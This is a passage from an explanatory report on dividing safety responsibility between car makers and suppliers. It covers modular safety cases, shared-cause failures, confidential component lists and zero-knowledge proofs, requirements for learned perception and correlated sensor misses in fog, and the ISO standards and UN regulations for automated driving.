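McGeorge and Glomsrud demonstrate the method on an abstract system with three components. They need eight modules: one for the system, three for the components and four for the connections. The motorway function would need many more modules, and its connections might well outnumber its components.

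### Digital Dependability Identities

If each supplier delivers its fault trees, contracts and arguments in a different format, the manufacturer's engineers have to copy them by hand. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) proposes a machine-readable package called a *Digital Dependability Identity*, or DDI. The supplier creates it during design, issues it with the component and keeps it up to date for as long as the component is in use.

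A DDI for the camera would contain its safety requirements, the argument that it meets them, and supporting evidence such as fault trees. It would also describe how failures pass through the camera, what the camera needs from other components, and how far others can trust the claims. Suppliers could keep using their own tools and convert the results into an open exchange format, leaving out details that would reveal their designs.

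The proposal includes several automatic or partly automatic steps:

- Programs combine the components' packages into one for the system.
- When a supplier changes a component, they help engineers find the parts of the argument that the change affects.
- They propose integrity levels for the components, based on a proposed architecture.
- They compare what one component guarantees with what another demands.

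The change analysis could save a lot of work. Schneider and colleagues note that a car company may need safety arguments for over a thousand versions of its powertrain control each year.

*Conditional safety certificates* are an early way to compare guarantees and demands. In one example, a tractor lets an attached machine control its speed and steering. Manufacturers cannot test every combination in advance, so the tractor and machine exchange their guarantees and demands when a farmer connects them. Experts still have to check the safety argument by hand before they issue a certificate. The certificates can also require extra evidence from the running system, because safe components can be unsafe in combination. Schneider and colleagues considered the certificates not yet mature enough.

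The EU research project DEIS took up the idea. In *DEIS*, Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017) describe four planned applications: a monitor for the driver's health, a simulator for automated driving functions, the European train control system and an app for cancer specialists. They also outline a supply-chain scenario close to the one in the example. The manufacturer sends out its requirements, each supplier returns a DDI with its argument and evidence, and the manufacturer assembles the overall safety case, partly with software. Armengaud and colleagues expected a "strong efficiency increase", but the paper predates the trials and has no measurements.

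*Development Framework for Longitudinal Automated Driving Functions with Off-board Information Integration* (2019) later applied DDIs to a car that adapts its speed to traffic lights. The car uses a DDI to decide whether to accept information from a traffic light about its red and green phases. This shows that a program can evaluate DDIs while a car is in use, but it provides little evidence about whether a supplier can hide a camera's design in a DDI and still give the manufacturer enough information.

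### One shared cause in a hundred

All these methods need information about what is outside the individual components. A short calculation shows how much can go wrong when some of that information is missing.

Suppose a function has two redundant channels and fails only if both are down. Each channel fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1,000 FIT, and only a test can reveal the failure. The car tests both channels every 10 hours, so a failed channel goes unnoticed for 5 hours on average. The probability that a particular channel is down at any moment is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying this by the other channel's failure rate gives 5 × 10⁻¹² per hour for failures in that order. Either channel can fail first, so the function's total failure rate is 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

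Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. These failures alone occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour (1 per cent of 10⁻⁶). This is a thousand times the earlier result and equals 10 FIT, the entire budget for an ASIL D goal.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Loss of both channels (per hour) | In FIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | about 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
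| 1% | about 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| 10% | about 10⁻⁷ | 100 |

More frequent tests hardly help. If the car tests the channels every hour, the rate of independent double failures falls to 10⁻¹², but the rate of shared failures stays at 10⁻⁸.

The camera and the radar in the example are far more reliable than these channels, and the manufacturer's cautious budget already counts each undetected failure of either sensor as violating the goal. The danger arises when a manufacturer relies on redundancy to justify cheaper channels.

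The suppliers' models would not reveal the problem. Suppose both channels contain the same type of voltage regulator, as the camera and radar do in the earlier example, and a bad batch stops working above a certain temperature. Both suppliers correctly include 10 FIT for the regulator. But one calls it "VR3" and the other "U17", or both have merged its failure rate into a total, so the manufacturer's program treats the two failures as independent. The program found the shared voltage dip because the power supply was outside both boxes and connected to each, whereas the regulators are inside the boxes.

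Shared software can be even harder to handle, because a bug has no failure rate. If both channels use the same timestamp library, and its counter overflows after 50 days, both may stop at the same moment even though all their hardware is working.

Contracts do not remove the difficulty either. Benveniste and colleagues work through an example with a control unit and a monitoring unit that shuts the system down if the control unit fails. When they combine the contracts for normal operation and for failures, the result assumes that the two units will not fail together, which neither unit can guarantee. Schneider and colleagues similarly state that their automatic allocation of integrity levels holds only if the model's assumptions about independence are correct. *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns* (Dantas and Nigam, 2021) describes common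 safety designs and their assumptions in a form suited to automated reasoning. This could remind engineers to check whether two channels have different implementations, but they would still need the facts from the suppliers.

There is no good general figure for the share of failures that have a common cause. In cloud computing it can be far above 1 per cent. Zhai (2015), in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, cites a Google estimate that close to 37 per cent of failures in its storage system were correlated. Cars are too different for this number to be applied to a brake system, but it is a reason not to assume that the share is zero.

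### Lists, joint analysis and a trusted third party

The most direct remedy is for every supplier to declare the parts that other suppliers might also use, as the camera supplier does under its sample agreement. Each entry should give the maker, version and factory where these matter. All suppliers have to use the same names, or a program will miss matches. For cloud systems, Zhai identifies software packages by their standard name and version number.

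Suppliers have reasons to refuse. *VeriSBOM* (2026), a paper on lists of software components, points out that customers could use such a list to bypass a Tier 1 supplier and buy directly from its sub-suppliers. Attackers could also search it for components with known weaknesses. A supplier may therefore prefer to hide some entries. *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange* (Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to encrypt selected parts of a list while still letting the recipient detect tampering, which adds less than a kilobyte per list. If both suppliers encrypted the entry for a shared regulator, only someone with the keys to both lists could tell from the lists that it was shared.

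The joint analysis of dependent failures begins with a match on the lists. The engineers need to know what makes the voltage regulator fail, whether the same event would affect both sensors, and what each sensor would then do. The camera supplier might report that its camera sends nothing, which the computer detects, while the radar supplier finds that its radar repeats old measurements. The companies could then choose regulators from different makers or add a circuit that monitors the voltage. The manufacturer can talk to each supplier separately so that neither sees the other's design, but its own engineers have to understand both.

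If the suppliers do not want the manufacturer to see the lists, a third party could compare them. Zhai built such an auditing system for cloud services and suggests that an insurer or a non-profit organisation could run it. In a small test, the system detected that two supposedly redundant copies of a storage service were running on the same physical server, where the management software had automatically placed them. In a simulated data centre with 27,648 servers and 2,880 switches and routers, it found about 90 per cent of the relevant dependencies within three hours.

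For the motorway function, a testing firm could collect the four suppliers' lists and report only the matches. The suppliers would have to trust the firm, and someone would have to pay it to repeat the comparison after every design change. The missing 10 per cent would also matter more in a car, because one overlooked regulator might use up the whole budget.

### Finding a match without showing the list

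Cryptography can replace part of the trust in a third party. Zhai also tested a method with which companies can count the parts they have in common without showing one another their lists. For three suppliers, it works like this:

1. Each supplier turns every entry on its list into a fixed-length code, encrypts the codes with its own key and shuffles them.
2. It passes the result to the next supplier, which adds its own encryption and shuffles again.
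3. After a full round, all three suppliers have encrypted every list. The order of encryption makes no difference, so identical parts now have identical codes.
4. The suppliers compare the codes and count the matches.

The computation took each of three participants about 200 seconds when each had 100,000 entries. A list of car parts would be much shorter, so the computation would be fast enough.

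A bigger problem is that the suppliers learn how many parts they share, but not which ones. Three matches could be three harmless connectors, or they could include the regulator. Zhai also converts the count into a similarity score by dividing the number of shared parts by the total number of distinct parts. If two sensors have 400 parts each and share only the regulator, the score is 1 in 799, which makes them look almost perfectly independent. Such a score can help a customer choose between cloud providers, but it is a poor measure for a safety case.

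The method also assumes that everyone enters an honest list. A supplier could leave out an embarrassing part, or enter a single part number to find out whether a competitor uses it. Zhai suggests that participants sign and keep their data so that an independent authority can occasionally check it.

*zkSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a customer to ask whether a supplier's software contains a particular component. The supplier first publishes a short code that commits it to its list of software components without revealing the contents. When the customer later asks about a component with a known flaw, it receives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows whether the component is on the list and directly reveals nothing else. In tests on more than 43,000 real software lists, each operation took well under a second. Some information still leaks, because anyone can look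 up which public packages depend on which others. On average, a proof that a component is absent gives away fewer than two additional components.

With this method, the manufacturer could ask both sensor suppliers about the regulator as soon as it had reason to suspect that part. It could also ask about each item in a catalogue of common chips and libraries, although a supplier would probably limit the number of questions, since the manufacturer could reconstruct the list from enough answers. A proof cannot show that the original list was complete. *TrustBOM* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the supplier proves that a hidden list complies with a rule.

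### Proving what a hidden design does

*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes how a supplier can prove that a secret model of a system meets a public specification. The supplier produces a mathematical certificate that the model meets the specification, commits itself to the model with a code, and then proves in zero knowledge that the certificate is valid for the committed model. For the camera, the specification might be that it never stays stuck after a fault without marking its report invalid.

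Within two hours, the more general of Berrang and colleagues' two prototypes could handle about 4,096 states, the number of combinations of 12 on-off switches. The other reached about two million states, or 21 switches, but works only for systems that follow simple linear rules. These sizes may be enough for a small fault-handling routine, but they are not enough for a whole camera. The specification and the certificate are public and may reveal something about the design, and Berrang and colleagues leave open how to prevent this systematically.

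*Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) does something similar for hardware by proving that a hidden circuit without memory computes what its specification requires. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing*, Koll, Abbas and Rosulek (2026) use tests instead of a complete proof, and keep both the design and the detailed specification secret. Their program generates a test in less than 80 milliseconds, and the process takes less than six times as long as it would without the secrecy. This could suit a manufacturer that does not want to show its traffic scenarios to the camera supplier.

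These methods could provide evidence that a hidden component satisfies its contract, but they do not establish that two components are independent. For example, the camera and radar suppliers could both deliver valid proofs for designs that contain the same regulator. A proof also applies only to the model the supplier committed to, so the manufacturer still needs evidence that the factory builds that design.

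### Safety black boxes since 2019

The experts in the 2019 focus group knew that researchers had proposed modular safety cases, but did not use them. *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems* suggests that existing proposals depended too much on a particular architecture, notation or set of tools, and that none could handle a car maker's many product variants. The experts wanted a way to update only the affected part of a safety case after a change, and a common standard for exchanging safety contracts.

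The methods have since become easier to use. McGeorge and Glomsrud designed theirs so that specialists can write a module without learning the theory of contracts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Excel templates, from which programs generate the diagrams of a safety case that may have more than 150 parts. The paper includes a case study of an automated driving system from the British company Wayve.

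Failure models and safety contracts still seem difficult to use across several organisations. In the German research project autotech.agil, partners worked on four automated prototype vehicles whose software services were already black boxes in technical terms, with interfaces that did not depend on the code behind them. But Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) report in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* that it was often unclear what performance information each partner needed at the interfaces. They recommend appointing coordinators to bring together the safety engineers' requirements and the developers' knowledge of how each function can fail.

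A *White paper* (2026) on transferring civilian research to defence concludes that re-examining only the arguments affected by a software change still requires new modular approaches. The common exchange standard that the experts asked for seems to be missing, although the open format behind DDIs was an attempt at one. A camera supplier with five customers may therefore have to prepare the same failure model in five forms.

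## Perception that is learned from data

The failure models and contracts described so far suit parts that either work or break. The camera's recognition software is different because its supplier trained it instead of programming it. The supplier adjusted a neural network until its answers mostly matched the labels people had given to vehicles and pedestrians in a huge number of road images. The trained network misses some objects even when all the hardware is working, and nobody can trace those misses to a particular line of code.

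The manufacturer in the example must also consider people who walk onto the motorway after a breakdown. The obvious requirement for the camera is "Detect every pedestrian." *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) quotes an engineer whose customers make much the same demand, to "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". No supplier can honestly agree to this. A supplier could agree to a rate, such as missing at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but the two companies would then have to agree on what the rate means.

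### What counts as a miss

A recognition network usually gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the supplier sets the threshold above which the camera reports a pedestrian. A lower threshold finds more real pedestrians but also produces more false reports, and braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there is also a hazard. An interviewee in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) asked whether finding every object would be good enough if only half of the reported objects were real. The requirement therefore needs to specify a rate for false reports as well as one for detection. The manufacturer has to choose the balance between them because it knows how the car reacts to each kind of error.

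The companies also have to agree on what to count. For example, a test might show 100 pedestrians in 100 pictures each, and the camera might miss 5 per cent of these 10,000 appearances. It could have missed each pedestrian in five scattered pictures, leaving gaps that the driving software can easily fill, or it could have missed five pedestrians completely.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the University of Waterloo and the supplier DENSO, deals with this by counting dangerous patterns of misses instead of misses in single pictures. A pattern might cover every drive in which the software misses an object within 20 metres in at least 30 per cent of the pictures. The method starts with the permitted rate of crashes caused by perception errors and divides it among dangerous situations. For each situation, it sets separate limits on how often the situation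 arises, how often the dangerous pattern of misses occurs and how often a crash follows. The camera supplier can test how often the pattern occurs. The manufacturer has to provide the other two figures and work out which patterns are dangerous, since that depends on its driving software and brakes.

Without such a link, the numbers for the vehicle and the component have little to do with each other. Salay and colleagues cite an earlier template with one claim about crashes per million miles and another that a detector finds traffic lights in 87 per cent of pictures. Nothing in the template connects the two. (Their own argument assumes that all other parts of the automated driving system work as designed, so it covers perception errors only.)

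A miss rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. A camera that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on dry roads in daylight may miss 1 in 20 on a rainy night. The requirement therefore has to refer to the ODD, but companies often discover the exact ODD during development. A safety engineer told Heyn and colleagues that the team keeps changing the function and adding limits until it can accept all the remaining problem conditions. The manufacturer therefore has to specify the camera using an ODD that depends on the camera's test results.

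### Nineteen people from five companies

Heyn and colleagues studied how companies cope with these difficulties. Between December 2021 and April 2022, they held seven group interviews with 19 people from three international vehicle manufacturers, one supplier and one annotation company, which marks objects in pictures. Each session lasted 90 to 120 minutes. The researchers then presented preliminary findings at a workshop in Gothenburg, where 25 people from industry, five of them interviewees, discussed them and voted on their importance. Habibullah and colleagues analysed the same interviews with a focus on requirements, so neither paper is independent confirmation of the other.

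About 17 of the 19 interviewees talked about breaking requirements down. One interviewee starts from a limit of one collision in a billion hours, draws a functional architecture and gives each part its own requirement. This is the usual method, and it works until it reaches the trained component. An engineer can estimate how accurate the camera has to be, but can't tell how precisely people must annotate the training images without knowing how the software uses them. The requirement may pass from the manufacturer to the supplier's system engineers, then to its developers and finally to an annotation company, and some of its meaning can be lost at each step. One interviewee also described clients who sent well-written accuracy requirements, then supplied data that made them impossible to meet.

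The companies had no common way to specify data. One wrote Word documents that stated how much data it needed and how the data should be distributed. Others worked in a loop. They recorded and annotated some data, trained a model, looked for cases where it was weak or uncertain, and searched for more examples of those cases. A specification written this way is complete only when the work is nearly finished. At the workshop, variety ranked above correctness as a quality of data, but nobody had a good measure of variety. One interviewee wondered how to tell whether a dataset contained enough children and enough variety among them.

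In annotation, the interviewees worried more about inconsistency than imprecision. A box that is two pixels too wide does less harm than hundreds of annotators interpreting the same instructions differently and assigning the same type of object to different classes from one picture to the next. Habibullah and colleagues give the example of annotators marking whether a vehicle is "in our lane", when it is unclear which lane that is during a lane change. Time limits, such as 20 seconds per picture, can make the results worse. Some instructions also don't specify whether an annotator who isn't sure should guess or mark the object as unclear.

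The evidence that consistency is the most pressing annotation problem is weak. Consistency received about 5 of the 31 votes on annotation, one more than the next items, and the clearest remarks about it came from a single group interview. The findings on cost may also be out of date. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes newer tools that mark most objects automatically and leave people to check the difficult scenes. These tools should reduce disagreement between annotators, but they can also make the same mistake in every picture.

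### Contracts for something nobody can specify

Traditionally, a purchasing manager sends a drawing to five companies and picks the cheapest offer. One interviewee at a company working on autonomous driving said this was almost impossible for trained software. That company had chosen suppliers with whom it could make changes without renegotiating commercial terms each time. Manufacturers also pressed suppliers for better quality metrics, but a supplier's engineer said it was very hard to come up with any.

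Suppliers' limited transparency was a further problem. To build a safety case, the manufacturer needs to know which data the supplier used and how people annotated it. It may also need this information in court, where one interviewee thought that simply believing the supplier would not count as due diligence. But a safety engineer said that suppliers treat their details as intellectual property and normally show them to outsiders only in on-site joint reviews. This is one engineer's account, though it agrees with what Nouri and colleagues heard from other experts about a year later.

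Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid conventional sourcing for such software and form development partnerships with less bureaucracy. They also recommend common metrics for data variety, open-source tools that both sides can use, and a record of why the developers selected each part of the data. The case for the record is strong, because without one nobody can later explain a gap in the data. The case for partnerships rests on interviewees' preferences, and the study does not compare the safety or cost of projects under the two arrangements. A looser contract also makes it harder to establish who promised what. A reasonable compromise would be for the DIA to fix the metrics, the test procedure and each side's access to the data, and to let the target values change by written agreement.

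### Requirements debt

Even a good requirement can become outdated as the software changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, use the term *requirements debt* for outdated, incomplete or contradictory requirements that accumulate and cause work later. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners, at companies such as Volvo, Zenseact and Aptiv, and 3 researchers. The interviewees described requirements that kept changing along with models, sensors and rules.

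A new lens shows how such debt can build up in the motorway example. The camera supplier doubles the field of view from 60 to 120 degrees so that the camera sees cars cutting in earlier, but keeps the same image chip with 1,920 pixels across. A lorry 2.5 metres wide and 150 metres away used to cover about 31 pixels and now covers about 15. Several kinds of debt follow:

- **Semantic drift.** The requirements document still describes detection at 150 metres, but the retrained software now behaves differently at that distance.
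- **Validation backlog.** The old test results no longer apply, and the supplier releases further updates before anyone has repeated the tests.
- **Calibration debt.** The manufacturer has to realign the camera's and the radar's reports but puts it off.
- **Integration debt.** Nobody has a reliable list of which other requirements depended on the old lens.

Saeeda and Abraham suggest a *debt register*, a list of overdue tests and other gaps. Between companies, the register would be most useful if both the manufacturer and the supplier could see it. The camera supplier could enter "150-metre detection not yet retested with new lens", and the manufacturer could limit the speed of its test vehicles while the entry remained open.

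A machine learning engineer in the study added that a new version may do worse at one task if it does better at a more important one. In a supply chain, it matters who makes that judgement. If a camera update detects more cars but fewer motorcycles, the camera supplier cannot know how well the radar would make up for the missed motorcycles. The manufacturer should therefore get results for each type of object, not only an average.

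The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common or expensive they are. Saeeda and Abraham leave measuring requirements debt and its costs to future research, and they did not test whether a debt register helps.

### The camera and the radar in fog

Statistical requirements are especially tricky to divide between two sensors. In the example, the car brakes if either the camera or the radar reports a slower vehicle in time. The manufacturer decides that both may miss the same vehicle in at most 1 of every million encounters. It therefore lets each sensor miss 1 in 1,000, since 0.001 × 0.001 is 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

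Both suppliers test their sensors on a realistic mixture of weather in which 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog. Radar copes with fog far better than a camera, but the moisture can leave a film of water on the antenna, one of the impairments that Becker and colleagues listed. These are the results, with invented numbers:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss, per million encounters of all kinds |
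|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.4 |
| Fog | 1% | 5% | 2% | 10 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.4 |

Each supplier has met its target, but the car misses vehicles about ten times as often as the manufacturer allowed. Fog accounts for 96 per cent of the double misses. The correct calculation multiplies the two rates within each condition *k* and only then adds up the results:

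P(both miss) = Σ P(*k*) × P(camera misses | *k*) × P(radar misses | *k*)

Two sensors that use different physics may still both get worse in fog, and then their errors are correlated. Even if their misses are independent within each of two conditions, such as fog and clear weather, the overall rate at which both sensors miss equals the product of their individual overall miss rates only if at least one sensor misses equally often in both conditions.

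The figure of 10.4 double misses per million is correct only if the two sensors' errors are independent within fog. Suppose that a tenth of the foggy encounters happen in dense fog, where the camera misses 41 per cent of vehicles and the radar 11 per cent, and that each misses 1 per cent in light fog. The averages for fog are still 5 and 2 per cent, but the total rises to about 46 double misses per million. If the engineers leave other conditions out of the calculation, they can miss more correlation between the errors. Salay and colleagues' method helps because it splits the rates by perception conditions, but the engineers still have to think of the right conditions.

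The manufacturer could give each supplier a separate target for fog. Clear weather accounts for 0.4 of the permitted 1 per million, which leaves 0.6 for fog. If the radar's miss rate stays at 2 per cent, the camera can miss at most 0.3 per cent of vehicles in fog instead of 5 per cent, and its supplier would probably refuse that target.

It may be easier to exclude fog from the ODD. If the car recognised fog and handed over to the driver in time in 95 per cent of foggy encounters, about 0.5 double misses per million would remain in fog and 0.9 in total. The car would then have to detect that it is leaving its ODD, a new requirement that Habibullah and colleagues count among the main challenges. If the camera is used for this, it may fail to recognise the fog at the same moments when it fails to see the lorry, so the 95 per cent would have to hold for those moments in particular.

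To measure how often both sensors miss the same vehicle, someone has to record them at the same time on one test vehicle, because separate tests don't show whether the misses coincide. To show with 95 per cent confidence that both sensors miss a vehicle in at most 0.006 per cent of foggy encounters, the manufacturer would need about 50,000 such encounters with no joint miss. Collecting that many in ordinary driving would take 5 million encounters, so the test drivers would have to seek out fog. Neither supplier has a reason to pay for this, since each can already show that its own sensor meets its target.

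### Triggering conditions, datasets and evidence

Three ISO documents deal with parts of this problem. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) has a clause on distributed SOTIF activities and another on finding functional insufficiencies and their *triggering conditions*. When fog makes a lorry's outline too faint for the camera's software to recognise, the fog is the triggering condition and the software's inability to recognise such a faint outline is the insufficiency. The camera supplier documents such conditions, and the manufacturer compares them with those documented by the radar supplier.

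According to the British standards body BSI, validation must also cover enough of the intended environment to discover unknown triggering conditions. If the manufacturer's test drivers find that the camera misses lorries carrying mirrors, they have to tell the supplier, which may need the recordings to train a better version.

The second document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, among other causes. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still covers and where they need ISO/PAS 8800, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for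 AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists six inputs for deriving the AI system's own requirements. In the motorway example, these inputs would probably come from both companies.

| Input | In the example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Functional requirements | Report vehicles and pedestrians ahead | Manufacturer |
| Safety requirements allocated to the AI system | Maximum miss rates in clear weather and in fog | Manufacturer, with the supplier's agreement |
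| Definition of the input space | Motorways, weather, light, speeds up to 130 km/h | Manufacturer |
| AI safety properties | Nearly identical pictures give the same answer | Supplier |
| Safety analyses of the AI system | Causes of a lorry dropping off the list | Supplier |
| Insufficiencies found in operation | Missed motorcycles in customers' cars | Manufacturer |

The next step is to turn these requirements into requirements for data. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm describe how ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost like a component. Engineers write requirements for it, design it, collect and annotate the data, verify and validate it, and maintain it while the cars are in use. They also analyse what could go wrong in the first three of these phases. The dataset should have properties such as accuracy, completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. For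 example, a dataset without night pictures is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night.

Independence means that no information leaks between the training data and the test data. A video recorded at 20 frames per second contains long runs of nearly identical frames. If the supplier shuffles these frames and splits them between the two sets, the test mainly measures how well the network has memorized the video. Frames recorded on the same streets in the same weather cause a similar problem when they appear in both sets.

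The camera supplier may depend on another company to keep its datasets independent. It could require the firm that collects its data to deliver 2,000 encounters in fog from at least 40 separate drives, and to label each picture with its drive and place. The supplier could then keep every drive entirely in one dataset. This independence is between the datasets for one model. The camera and radar could still both be weak in fog if their suppliers bought data from the same firm and it drove only in southern Spain. The manufacturer would have to ask both suppliers where their data came from.

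Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 starts too late. It assumes that someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. They argue that the existing standards do not provide those rates for a Level 3 system. The fog example supports their objection, since the mistake happened before either supplier began work.

The technical specification ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the complete automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It replaced a report from 2020 and includes safety requirements, criteria for acceptable risk, the verification of elements, monitoring of cars in use, and an annex on AI. Its safety case has a layered structure, which suits a supply chain. In the example, the data company would report how it collected and annotated the pictures. The camera supplier would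 use that report to support its claimed miss rates, and the manufacturer would use those rates in the argument for the whole car. The specification also deals with assumptions about things outside the driving system, such as user training.

The summary that each layer passes to the one above can hide a weakness. A camera supplier could report a "miss rate below 0.1 per cent" even if the test had included no fog. The supplier should therefore report the share of each condition in the test data along with the rate.

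### A camera that reports its own performance

In addition to being tested beforehand, the camera could report how well it is working while the car is driving. Schubert and colleagues describe how engineers in the autotech.agil project decided which *performance indicators* the parts of a self-driving prototype should send to one another.

The process has three roles besides the recommended coordinators. Safety engineers select scenarios and set safety requirements. Function experts know how each function works and can fail, and system engineers know how the parts connect.

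The safety engineers work from the top down. In one example, a pedestrian uses a crossing, and the engineers want to know the probability that the car has failed to detect someone. The car cannot measure this directly, because its perception output does not include the people it missed, so the function experts propose indicators that it can measure. Several networks can process the same image, and disagreement among them suggests that the result is uncertain. Time of day, weather and the car's speed can also serve as indicators, because they affect perception.

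The function experts also work from the bottom up, starting with what could go wrong. The sun may overexpose the picture, a plastic bag may cover the lens or the processor may overheat. They propose a temperature reading and a flag that shows whether something is impairing the perception function. If the whole processor fails, it cannot report anything, so separate hardware has to check for a regular "heartbeat" signal.

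All the proposals go into a shared log with a description, a unit and a range of possible values. The coordinators merge duplicates and add how uncertain each indicator is. The system engineers then define an interface for each one, or send it back for discussion if the network or the hardware cannot support it. For the motorway camera, the log might contain these entries:

| Indicator | Range | Proposed because |
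|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five networks | 0 to 1 | The car cannot measure missed vehicles directly |
| Estimated visibility | 0 to 1,000 m | Fog affects both sensors |
| Lens blocked | Yes or no | Dirt can cover the lens |
| Processor temperature | −40 to 125 °C | Overheating slows recognition |

Such indicators would help with the fog problem without revealing how the camera recognises anything. If the camera reports a visibility of 80 metres, the driving software can slow down or ask the driver to take over.

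The process does not set the value at which the car should react, and that decision is hard to divide between companies. On a wet road, a car that starts braking after half a second and slows by 5 metres per second every second can stop within 80 metres only if it is travelling at about 93 km/h or less. The manufacturer can calculate this limit, but the camera supplier has to say how often the true distance is 50 metres when the camera reports 80. A disagreement score of 0.4 is even less useful to the manufacturer unless the supplier explains how many vehicles the camera misses at that score, and a software update may change that number.

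About 40 institutions took part in the project, and the engineers used the process to specify and document interfaces for several functions. Schubert and colleagues found that it clarified who was responsible for what. They did not achieve fully traceable documentation, and they do not report how well the indicators predicted missed objects. The most dangerous case is a network that is wrong with high confidence. If all five networks were trained on data without fog, they may well all wrongly classify a foggy road as empty.

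### One model from pixels to steering

All these arrangements are designed for a camera that delivers a list of objects. An *end-to-end* model can learn to turn sensor data directly into a driving path or commands, without such a list. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *monolithic* models, which combine perception, planning and control in a single network, from *modular* ones, whose separate parts have defined connections but are trained together. Abbaspour and colleagues add models that also work with language and can explain their decisions in words.

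With a monolithic model, much of the division described so far no longer applies. The model does not output the objects it detects, so the requirement "The camera reports the distance to each vehicle ahead" has no output to refer to, and nobody can measure a miss rate in the usual way. The camera supplier may deliver only pictures and the radar supplier only raw measurements, while the company that trains the model takes over nearly all the responsibility for perception. The sensor requirements become simpler, but the requirement left for that company is almost as broad as the safety goal.

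The B(D) + B(D) split between camera and radar also fails, because it depended on two separate ways to detect a lorry and a single network now interprets both sensors. A mistake in that network can make the car fail to respond to a lorry that is clearly visible in both sets of data. The manufacturer would need another way to trigger the brakes, such as a conventional emergency braking system with its own sensor and software.

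Training the parts of a modular model together makes the model harder to divide between suppliers than it looks. The training program traces an error in the driving path back through all the parts and adjusts each of them, which normally requires access to the inside of every part. Two suppliers that want to keep their networks secret would have to let one company train both, or agree on a technical way to exchange only the corrections. Afterwards, neither could easily update its part alone, because the other part has learned to work with the old version.

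Kou and colleagues suggest dividing the hazard analysis by stage of development as well as by component. Because an ordinary STPA would treat the whole model as one controller, they also analyse the model's internal parts and five stages of its development: scene design, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. They apply the method to a Level 3 motorway function with a modular model. Their analysis includes hazards that begin long before the car drives, for instance when an incomplete choice of road scenes biases the training data.

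Separate companies could also be responsible for the recordings, the annotation and the training, and each would need a DIA with dataset requirements instead of electrical ones. The case study shows that analysts can find hazards at these stages, but it involved no separate suppliers, so it does not show that contracts could assign responsibility for those hazards. A dangerous manoeuvre would also be hard to trace to one stage, because missing data and poor training can produce the same mistake.

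Schubert and colleagues consider modular designs still necessary because they are more transparent and let separate teams develop or replace parts. Even a monolithic model still has boundaries at the sensors and at the driving path it proposes. A manufacturer could buy a separate program that checks each path and rejects any that comes too close to another vehicle. The supplier of that program could accept a clear requirement, such as a minimum distance. But the program would need its own way of locating other vehicles, and if it relied on the same camera and radar as the model, fog could cause errors in both.

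## Who answers for the whole vehicle

The car in the example could hit a lorry in fog even if the camera and the radar both met their targets. The interface agreements record which company promised which miss rate, and the manufacturer may be able to use them to recover money from a supplier. But neither the lorry driver nor the authority that approved the car signed those agreements, so approval and recall law name a company that has to answer to outsiders.

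### The UN rules of June 2026

The newest rules for automated driving come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. It adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The rules have two versions with largely the same content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Japan and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement whose parties include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

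Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" in June, which does not fit the notice.) The global version has no such date for the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each party is expected to start work on bringing all or part of the text into national law, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds that it can't.

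Under both versions, the manufacturer needs an audited *safety management system*, the processes by which it controls risk from design to the end of the vehicle's life. It must also present a safety case, and monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. The rules contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and later reporting, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary on the draft by the law firm Sidley, also treats the safety case as central.

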